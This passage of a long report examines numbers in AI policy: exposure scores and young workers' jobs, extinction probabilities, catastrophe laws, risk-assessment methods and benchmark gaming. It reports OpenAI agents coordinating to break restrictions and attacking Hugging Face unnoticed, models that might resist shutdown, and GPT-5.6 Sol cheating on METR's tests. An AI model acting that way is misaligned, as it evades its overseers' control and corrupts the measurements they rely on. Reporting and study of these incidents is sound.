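The 19 per cent compares young workers' employment in exposed jobs with what it would have been if it had grown as it did in other jobs. It does not mean that AI took the jobs of a fifth of young workers, whose total employment fell by only about 2 per cent. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them.

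The size of the gap depends on what else the comparison accounts for. The next table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026. It covers workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that ADP had served since 2018.

| Factors taken into account | Difference in growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
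| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The last estimate is too imprecise to rule out a true difference of zero. Education matters most, which has two possible explanations. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, which may have hurt young graduates independently of AI. Or AI may be hurting them through their education, if it is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as the two ends of a range, but the range is wide.

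Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline afterwards was likely anyway. But by late 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other jobs, and they have since fallen about 17 points below it.

The payroll sample over-represents large firms, and the gap looks much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew 13.2 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth in ADP's payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference was only 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better. Part of the disagreement may come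 from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used the Anthropic index to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work with it. The 2023 scores don't make this distinction. Handing tasks over was associated with falling employment among young workers. For those aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 per cent lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing tasks over, and the difference shrank with age. Working with Claude was not associated with such a decline, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly higher employment.

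Claude itself sorted the requests, so this finding has the same weakness as GPT-4's ratings. The payroll records are confidential, so outsiders can't recheck them, though they can download results for each occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe all their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI has caused.

### The case for remote work as the cause

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that many researchers have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. A beginner who works from home is harder to supervise and learns more slowly from colleagues, so a firm gains less by hiring one. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the ones language models can help with. When Lambert and Schindler ranked occupations by exposure to AI, using the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and by suitability for remote work, the two rankings had a correlation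 of 0.77. Software developers are near the top of both, and electricians are near the bottom.

Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted the decline in junior hiring when considered alone. If one occupation was two standard deviations more exposed than another on either measure, its junior share of new hires had fallen about five percentage points further by 2025. When they put both measures into the same calculation, the effect of remote work persisted and that of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they couldn't distinguish from zero.

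Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap they found barely shrinks when they adjust for remote work. More exposed occupations also did worse than less exposed ones among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

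The dispute may therefore result from differences in the data. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and define juniors partly by position, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls and define them by age. Neither side has an experiment that randomly assigned AI or remote work to firms. Lambert and Schindler limit their conclusion to the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and they do not rule out large effects of AI elsewhere or later.

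Economists at the New York Fed also think remote work has contributed meaningfully to young graduates' difficulties. They point out that youth unemployment began to rise before generative AI spread widely.

Other findings are similarly mixed. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that several researchers have found less hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. Rost and Stephany list studies with contrary results, including one by Fairlie and Wu (2026) that found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US college graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees. Since graduates are far more likely to work in exposed jobs, the Institute doubts that AI is the main cause.

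Some of these results can be true together. A graduate who would once have become a programmer may now work in a shop or return to university. Employment of young programmers then falls, but she is not counted as unemployed. The unemployment figures are therefore weak evidence about who can still enter a particular profession, though they are good evidence against a general crisis.

The choice of exposure score seems to matter less than the choice of employment data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures, and each time employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 10 to 13 per cent. The Economic Innovation Group's *All Quiet on the AI Front* also used five measures, but it looked for wider effects, including people changing jobs or leaving the labour force. It found no clear disruption yet.

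### What the scores can justify

Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one. They don't predict when firms will adopt language models, and they note beside their list of the most exposed occupations that high exposure doesn't necessarily mean AI can fully automate the tasks. But their abstract uses looser wording, describing exposed tasks as ones that language models could leave "affected" or "impacted", which a reader could easily take to mean "lost".

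Economists at public institutions have used exposure more cautiously. They sorted jobs by it, then checked the data separately to see whether anyone had lost work. The New York Fed held exposure constant while comparing younger and older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau that groups industries by exposure and finds, in government records, a similar pattern of weaker employment among the young.

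Eloundou and colleagues say their results show that governments need to prepare, but they leave specific policies outside their study and refer readers to earlier work on education, training and the safety net. The scores can support general preparation of this kind because they indicate that language models could change office work more than roofing. They give much less support to a policy that assumes a particular number of redundancies, such as a fund sized to compensate 19 per cent of the workforce.

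Supporters of the scores can reasonably reply that governments have to decide where to send help before the damage is visible, and that a rough estimate is better than none. Brookings describes a study in which Manning and Aguirre (2026) use exposure this way. They first ask which groups and places are most exposed, then which of those could adapt more easily if AI did eliminate their jobs.

The second question is essential because help allocated by exposure alone would go to the wrong people. Occupations that need little or no preparation, such as dishwashing, had median pay of about $30,000 and an average β of 0.06 in the 2023 ratings. Those that usually need a bachelor's degree had median pay of about $77,000 and an average β of 0.47. If a retraining budget were divided in proportion to exposure, graphic designers and database administrators would get about eight times as much per head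 as dishwashers. Many of those professionals have savings and skills that would help them find other work, while a call-centre worker with the same score might have neither.

Each occupation also has a single score for workers of all ages. A 23-year-old accountant gets the same score as a 50-year-old, although the payroll data show a gap only for the younger accountant. A government that wanted to act on those data would do better to look directly at entry-level hiring.

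The right response also depends on why firms are hiring fewer beginners. Lambert and Schindler are fairly optimistic because they think firms can learn to train and supervise beginners who work from home. They write that more dramatic remedies would be needed if AI were the main cause. Some measures might help in either case. For instance, a subsidy for training new recruits would make beginners more attractive to a firm, whether it had stopped hiring them because AI does their simpler tasks or because nobody is in the office to teach them.

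## What have probabilities of catastrophe been used to justify?

A probability of catastrophe doesn't point to any particular policy, whereas a government can at least use an exposure score to decide which jobs to look at first. People have quoted figures between 10 and 25 per cent while arguing for a ban on advanced AI, for regulation, for more safety research, and for building the technology before somebody less careful does. Few of them seem to have chosen their policy because of the figure.

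### From a resignation post to the Senate

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a mathematician who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (International Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*). Coxon gave no percentage, but Evan Hubinger replied with his estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

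Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Earlier warnings drew far fewer. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, and about a million in two days for Mrinank Sharma's post about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon's argument was not new, and neither was the size of the number, since Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent was public before Coxon resigned.

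Lichtenberg suggests two reasons for the difference. The first is that the public had turned against data centres early in 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 per cent of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. People who already resented the industry may have been more willing to believe its employees' worst fears. The second is an *availability cascade*, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it, which leads more people to repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 125 million views are no evidence that Coxon is right.

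Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future, and that he would therefore soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

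But Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, contains no probability of extinction. They argued from events, such as more than 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinating to break the company's restrictions and OpenAI taking nearly two weeks to notice. They also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards.

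Sanders also called senators to a private briefing on 16 September. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) presents the briefing as a response to the researchers' warnings, while The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* links it to the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three invited speakers, had investigated those agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Hubinger's number may have made senators more eager to attend, but the bill did not result from it.

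### Why 10 per cent sounded like a failed inspection

Among AI researchers, a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains how differently the figure sounds outside the field, where almost nobody would accept such a risk from a drug or a nuclear reactor. It would be like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe.

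Hubinger based his estimate on his expectations about machines that nobody has built, whereas a figure from Boeing would presumably come from tests of real parts. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'* reports that he called the risk from existing models "low", and Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now". The estimate was also Hubinger's rather than Anthropic's. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* points out that the company had not officially assigned any probability to extinction. Anyone who thought that a company had measured its product and found it 10 per cent likely to kill everyone had misunderstood the estimate.

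Still, the public reaction was more reasonable than it may look to a forecaster, who treats not knowing as a reason to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. Outsiders applied the standard they knew from other dangerous products. An aircraft maker has to show that a new plane is safe before an airline may carry passengers in it, so if its engineers say they don't know whether it is safe, the plane fails that test.

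In the most worrying part of his reply, Hubinger, the head of alignment science at a leading AI company, said that the company had no plan for a problem it expected to face. He was describing the present, and he was in a position to know. This admission, too, would have been just as serious if he had put the risk at 3 per cent or given no number.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024, in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, that experts translate vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears. People can find similar numbers reassuring or alarming. Lina Khan thought 15 per cent made her an optimist, whereas "more than 10 per cent" horrified much of the public in September 2026.

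### Similar figures, different conclusions

| Person | Published figure | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% for extinction | Wants superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% for extinction within a decade | Works on alignment at Anthropic, which he believes is trying its best |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Signed a call for a six-month pause in 2023, and runs an AI company |
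| Dario Amodei | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Leads an AI company and supports regulation |

The figures do not all describe the same event. Amodei gave his 25 per cent at an Axios conference in Washington in September 2025. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he meant outcomes that could destabilise society or involve severe misuse, as well as threats to humanity's existence. He may therefore think extinction is less likely than Hubinger does. Amodei gave the remaining 75 per cent to a very good outcome, leaving no probability for an ordinary one.

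A developer using any of these numbers to make a decision also has to judge what its rivals would do. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who said he was writing in a personal capacity, explained that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible companies would otherwise win the race. Suppose a careful company thinks the risk is 10 per cent if it leads and 20 per cent if a reckless rival does. If the company quits and nothing else changes, the risk doubles, so it should stay.

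Quitting might also help to bring about a general halt, after which the risk would be 2 per cent. If the chance of a halt is *q*, the risk after quitting is 2*q* + 20(1 − *q*) per cent, which is below 10 only when *q* is above about 0.56. If the rival is only slightly more reckless, with a risk of 12 per cent rather than 20, quitting is better whenever *q* is above 0.2. The company's p(doom) is 10 per cent in both cases, so its decision depends on how much worse it believes its competitors are, and it has an obvious interest in believing that they are much worse.

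Coxon rejects this reasoning. He called Anthropic's decision to enter the race a "hubristic gamble", warned that people use excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster, and suggested a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, is also afraid, and expects people to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. Yet he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the day after Coxon left Anthropic, according to Axios. Both men explained their choices without relying on a percentage.

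A probability of catastrophe doesn't justify funding safety research without a view about whether the research would work. A sceptic might support the funding because the research is cheap, while someone who puts the probability at 90 per cent might oppose it because research gives companies an excuse to continue developing AI.

### Is a high p(doom) an advertisement?

A product that could kill everyone must be very powerful, and investors value powerful products. Hubinger wrote his post weeks before Anthropic expected to go public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people saw the post as either a blunder or "fear marketing". Some in Silicon Valley had already accused Amodei of exaggerating the risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business, as CBS News reported in November 2025 in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.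 Amodei replied that his concerns were genuine and that some of his claims could already be verified.

Coxon has the best answer to the charge that these warnings are advertising. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees' shares don't begin to vest until six, so he had no equity and nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He also said that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private, whereas an advertising campaign would need them to sound more alarmed in public. This is good evidence that he was sincere. But Coxon did not state a probability, and Hubinger, who did, did not resign.

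The defence of Hubinger has to rest on the trouble he caused his employer, which would make his statement a risky advertisement at best. Within a day the computer scientist Cal Newport had attacked the company in a post titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He welcomed Gary Marcus's call for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, and suggested that Congress should act next.

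Anthropic's lawyers then had to decide how to describe the danger to investors. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world* (2026) had raised this problem, since a company that says it might end civilisation is admitting to an extraordinary risk factor. The lawyers described the danger in words rather than numbers. The warnings quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that might "resist shutdown", and Reuters had to take its percentage from Hubinger.

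Anthropic's public prospectus devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, had devoted 38 pages to them in its own prospectus. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. He considered this "a governance issue" rather than an ordinary technology risk.

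Companies list risks partly so that shareholders can't later claim that nobody warned them, so the length of Anthropic's list is little evidence of how likely it thinks any of them is. But the list does show that Anthropic thinks fear of AI could hurt its business. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company warned that a serious incident at any AI company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. The article also notes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety, so some fear of AI in general may help it sell a product it presents as the careful choice.

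Both incentives are real, and both may influence the same statement. A sincere warning can still raise a company's valuation. Even a cynical warning can be accurate, so knowing why someone says 10 per cent does not show whether 10 per cent is a good estimate.

### What laws and companies measure instead

Legislators have written rules about catastrophic AI risk without saying how probable a catastrophe has to be. The numbers in these rules mostly concern the size of the harm or of the model.

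| Document | Harm | How likely it has to be |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable risk" |
| EU AI Act (2024) | "Systemic risk", such as serious effects on public health or safety | No figure |
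| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No figure; models have "High" or "Critical" capability |

New York later amended its law to bring it close to California's. Both states use "catastrophe" for events far smaller than those a p(doom) usually refers to. An event with 51 victims would qualify under California's law, while the disaster in the LEAP panel's forecasts would kill a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people. A regulator could see many legally defined catastrophes without learning much about the chance of extinction, although a few might reveal weaknesses that would matter in a larger disaster.

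The EU decides which general-purpose models need extra scrutiny partly by counting the arithmetic operations used to train them. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may pose a systemic risk, though the developer can try to rebut this. Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, on 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second. The total is 10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶, or just over 10²⁵ operations. The model would cross the EU threshold but use only about a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law begins to apply.

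An outsider with the company's records could repeat this calculation, which makes it much more like Porter's mechanical objectivity than a p(doom) is. But it measures effort, and a smaller model with better training could be more dangerous. Legislators accepted a crude measure that companies can't easily dispute in place of the danger they were worried about.

The EU's AI law defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but it sets no limit on that probability. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the law lets developers express their estimates in words or figures. Regulators do set numerical limits where engineers can defend them. American aviation guidance, for instance, accepts a failure that would destroy an airliner only if it is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. AI law probably lacks a similar limit because, as Narayanan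 and Kapoor would argue, no one could show whether a company had met it.

The companies' documents also use categories. OpenAI's framework bases safeguards on what a model could do, such as give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that one of its models might sabotage people's work and so contribute to a catastrophe. It rated that risk as very low but not completely negligible, though Anthropic staff quote percentages on X.

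The two kinds of statement are about different things, although together they look like a company telling regulators one thing and the public another. A report rates a particular existing model, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years of future models, presumably from every company. Hubinger made both kinds of statement himself, since he also called current models low-risk.

Low risk ratings for individual models can also be consistent with a much higher p(doom). If 20 models each carried a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe, a company could reasonably describe each one as low-risk, yet the total risk would be almost 10 per cent (1 − 0.995²⁰). This calculation treats the risks as independent, which they would not be, and nobody has measured such a risk for any single model. But a rating that covers only one release can't show whether risk is accumulating across releases, and a p(doom) is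 meant to describe that cumulative risk.

### Figures quoted after the decision

At least one official document cites a probability of extinction. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), a bill drafted in March 2026, would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public. It opens with findings, where legislators explain why they are acting. These include Hinton's "10 to 20 percent chance", listed between a prediction by Larry Ellison of Oracle about constant surveillance and the size of Meta's data centre in Louisiana. Sanders also quoted Amodei on the loss of entry-level jobs but left out his 25 per cent estimate.

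The bill's terms do not depend on the figure, and could have been the same if Hinton had said 1 per cent or 50. The draft counts a site as an AI data centre if it is used for AI at scale or has certain equipment, for example if it draws more than 20 megawatts and can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers. Construction could resume once new laws required the government to approve AI products before release, shared the wealth from AI, and protected electricity customers, among other things.

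Sanders and Casar's later bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also avoids probabilities in its central definition. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would depend on regulators' judgment of whether a system met that definition, rather than on forecasters' judgment of probabilities.

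One way to test whether a number changed a decision is to ask whether a different number would have led to a different decision. Hinton's figure fails this test in the data centre bill. Hubinger's also fails it in the bill to ban superintelligence, as far as the sequence of events shows. Much of the actual restriction of AI in the United States had other causes. Lichtenberg reports that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed data centres, moved to pause or restrict them over the summer, before Coxon became known. Local opposition had already blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.

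Forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are a better candidate for numbers that influenced a decision. The forecasters expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing tests within a few years, and the tournament showed that progress on those tests would do little to settle the dispute over AI's effects. The organisers say this helped persuade Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better tests. The decision was small, and the forecasts that informed it were about test scores, which the organisers could later check, not about extinction.

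The organisers say that their work has also informed AI companies' policies and that they have advised American national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the work led to better decisions, and it lacks the public accountability that Porter associates with official numbers. The organisers' claims may still be true, and private advice can be useful without a public method.

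### Numbers in the hands of challengers

The railroads and utilities that fought the Corps of Engineers attacked its figures, but opponents of the AI companies more often repeat the companies' figures. Sanders had earlier written to three AI chief executives asking them to stop building, and according to The Next Web he based his case on their public statements.

Newport treats Hubinger's estimate as a confession, though he doesn't believe the figure himself. He thinks that agents built on language models cannot become superintelligent on their own. In his view, whether or not the staff are right, the company is run by people who believe that what they are building may kill people on an enormous scale, and who carry on building it. Newport's proposal concerns a much narrower danger, the agents that companies equip with hacking tools and leave to work for days without supervision or safety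 checks. He argues that companies could stop developing these with almost no loss of revenue, and his argument would be the same if p(doom) were zero.

This changes how Porter's mechanism works. The Corps's opponents had reason to question its estimates, because high estimated benefits helped it get its dams. A high p(doom) embarrasses the company whose employee states it, so the company's critics have little reason to ask how the employee arrived at it. The people with a motive to examine the figure are those who oppose restrictions or who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, object to basing law on it. Hostile attention forced the Corps to develop stricter methods. Hubinger also got an enormous amount of hostile attention, but most of his critics took his number as given.

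Challengers can hold a company to some other numbers more easily than to a probability of catastrophe. According to Reuters, Anthropic has said that safety work took up about 6 per cent of its research computing in one sample week of July 2026, though its prospectus did not disclose how much it spends on safety. A legislator could ask why the share was not 20 per cent, and ask for the figure again the next July. Anthropic chose the week and decided what counted as safety, so an outside auditor would have to check both. The two weeks OpenAI took to discover what its agents were doing is a similar figure, because it describes something the company did and can be asked to do better.

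Sanders has also put Hinton's estimate to people outside the American debate. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, has published part of a discussion in which he asked two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, whether Hinton was exaggerating. Zeng answered, without giving a percentage of his own, that there was no scientific evidence or practical method to show that anyone could keep superintelligence safe.

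## Would stricter methods, other measures or fewer numbers serve better?

Some researchers want AI developers to calculate the risk of catastrophe as nuclear engineers and aircraft makers do. Others would keep asking experts for estimates but also ask them how much they don't know. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely much less on such numbers.

### Borrowing a method from nuclear engineers

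Engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened. They work out which sequences of events could cause an accident, estimate the probability of each step and combine the results. Suppose a cooling pipe in a nuclear plant breaks about once in 1,000 years, and the backup pump fails to start once in every 100 attempts. If the two failures are unrelated, they will coincide about once in 100,000 years. Engineers can estimate both failure rates before such an accident happens because pipes and pumps have failed often enough elsewhere.

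AI developers have no such records. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can't easily split a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates. They compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while it is running. Their version of the method, which they have built into a spreadsheet, relies much more on structured judgement:

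1. The assessors choose one aspect of the system. It may be something the system can do, a subject it knows about, a means of acting on the world such as internet access, or a part of society it could harm.
2. They imagine how this aspect could lead to harm and write out the chain of events. The system might do something dangerous well, such as breaking into a power company's network, or do something useful badly, such as diagnosing patients.
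3. They rate the harm on six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic.
4. They rate its likelihood on nine levels. Each level is a wide band of odds, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in a trillion.
5. They look up the two ratings in a table, which gives a risk level from 0 to 9.
6. They repeat this for the other aspects. A report card then shows the highest risk level they found.

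Assessors can rate a scenario's likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, as Carlsmith did. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a dangerous capability exists, a 2 per cent chance that someone misuses it if it does, and a 1 per cent chance that the misuse causes the harm, the scenario has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

Some of these inputs can come from experiments. For instance, testers might get past a model's safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts. An assessor could use that as partial evidence for one step, but she would have to judge whether real attackers would be as skilled and persistent as the testers. For later steps, such as how hospitals or banks would cope with an attack, she might have little to go on except her own judgement.

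When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons, revise their estimates and then adopt the highest one that remains. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this rule to avoid underestimating risks, but it makes the result depend on team size. Suppose each assessor has an independent one-in-five chance of ending up with a higher rating than her colleagues would give. A team of five would then produce the higher rating about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a single assessor. Reporting only the highest level can also hide risk. A system with ten scenarios at level 6 gets the same headline result as a system with one, though a second table shows how many scenarios the assessors found.

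Wisakanto and colleagues admit that the results "may not be perfectly reproducible" and that assessors with the wrong incentives could seriously degrade them. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than a precise answer to a narrow one. Their method requires assessors to write down their evidence, assumptions and the points where a different assumption would change the result. An outsider could use that record to challenge a particular step, which nobody can do with a bare p(doom). But two teams could follow every instruction and still reach different risk levels, so the method falls well short of mechanical objectivity.

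Computer crime is a better subject for calculation because attacks happen all the time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Suppose 50 groups each try four times a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected loss is 50 × 4 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $20 million a year. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, the loss would rise to $80 million.

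Murray and colleagues first estimate the loss without AI. They then ask experts how far a model with a given score on a hacking test would change each number in that estimate. The experts give a most likely value and a range, and a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges, which produces a spread of possible losses. An official can then say, for example, that annual damage has a 90 per cent chance of exceeding some amount.

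Few people know enough about both AI and the relevant crime, so Murray and colleagues also explore using language models to make estimates, after checking the models' answers against experts'. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), reports separate Delphi exercises with people and with language models. Agreement between the people and the models would be weak evidence, as it was when chatbots matched the median in AI Impacts' survey.

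Past records are a poor guide even to computer crime. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that attackers constantly adapt to new defences, so models built on old data soon go out of date. Murray and colleagues hope to extend their method to biological weapons and loss of control, but they have tested it most extensively on hacking. They don't claim it works for slow, diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market. Researchers estimating the risk of an AI takeover have no baseline of annual losses to start from.

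### How asylums came to cure nine patients in ten

A formula gives little protection if the institution being measured can choose its inputs. Porter found an extreme case in nineteenth-century mental asylums, whose governors and donors judged them partly by their cure rates.

In 1789, a committee of the House of Commons wanted to know whether King George III would recover from his madness. Francis Willis, an outsider among the royal doctors, was said to have cured nine in ten of the patients who came to him within three months of falling ill. When the committee asked Richard Warren, another of the king's physicians, whether he would want more evidence than Willis's word, he replied, "I certainly should."

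Asylums later kept the kind of records Warren wanted, and the results looked even better than Willis's. In Massachusetts, the cure rate for new patients briefly rose above 90 per cent. Yet by the end of the century, it had fallen below 20 per cent at some of the largest and most prominent asylums, and their directors couldn't understand how their predecessors had done so well.

In 1877 Pliny Earle, who ran an asylum in Northampton, Massachusetts, explained that Samuel Woodward, an earlier superintendent at Worcester, had calculated cure rates by dividing recoveries by discharges, leaving out patients who died in the asylum. If 100 patients entered, and 45 left recovered, five left without recovering, 20 died and 30 stayed, Woodward's method would give a cure rate of 45 out of 50, or 90 per cent, although only 45 per cent of those who entered had recovered.

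Earle also found that very few asylums had ever corrected their figures for relapses. He had not done so himself when he ran an asylum in New York. One of his own patients was admitted 59 times in 29 years and never stayed well, but was counted as recovered 46 times.

Poorhouses, like the directors, had an interest in the count. If a poorhouse sent a dying inmate to an asylum, the poorhouse recorded a discharge and the asylum recorded a death. In the late 1860s, French doctors began a campaign for uniform statistics, with common categories of disease and a common definition of a cure. It failed, partly because asylum directors did not control which patients they received, and later because the Franco-Prussian War cut the French off from their German colleagues.

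Porter uses the term *thin prescription* for judging a person or institution by a few numbers, or ideally by one. This gives people a reason to manipulate the numbers. An AI company that assessed its own models could leave out awkward scenarios, as Woodward left out deaths. But Earle could expose Woodward's method because the asylum had kept records, whereas nobody could recheck Willis's boast.

Developers can manipulate AI safety tests in the same way, by training a model to do well on a fixed test without making it safer in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 such tests. In 79 per cent of them, the main result was how often models passed or failed. Some testers present that rate as the probability of unsafe behaviour, although it describes only the prompts they chose.

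Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. One model refused 80.6 per cent of requests about violence and extremism, which made up 0.79 per cent of real use, and 84.8 per cent of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93 per cent. By their formula, requests about violence and extremism that the model fails to refuse would make up about 0.15 per cent of all queries, and those for sexual content about 0.90 per cent. But the paper gives 1.15 and 0.12 per cent, which reverses the order. Readers can catch the mistake because Yu and colleagues published both the formula and the inputs.

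### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A more recent problem with deciding what to count came up in June 2026, when the research group METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete half the time. It measures length by how long a human would need, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for ten hours, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

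In some of its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR considers reliable |

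The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the long tasks, which were the most informative ones for a model this capable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the problem to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone in bare feet and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

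Each rule is flawed. A model that cheats on a task may or may not be able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability and counting it as a success may overstate it. METR said it considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. If it had published only the 11.3-hour figure, it would have followed its own rule exactly, but readers would have thought the model about as capable as Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6.

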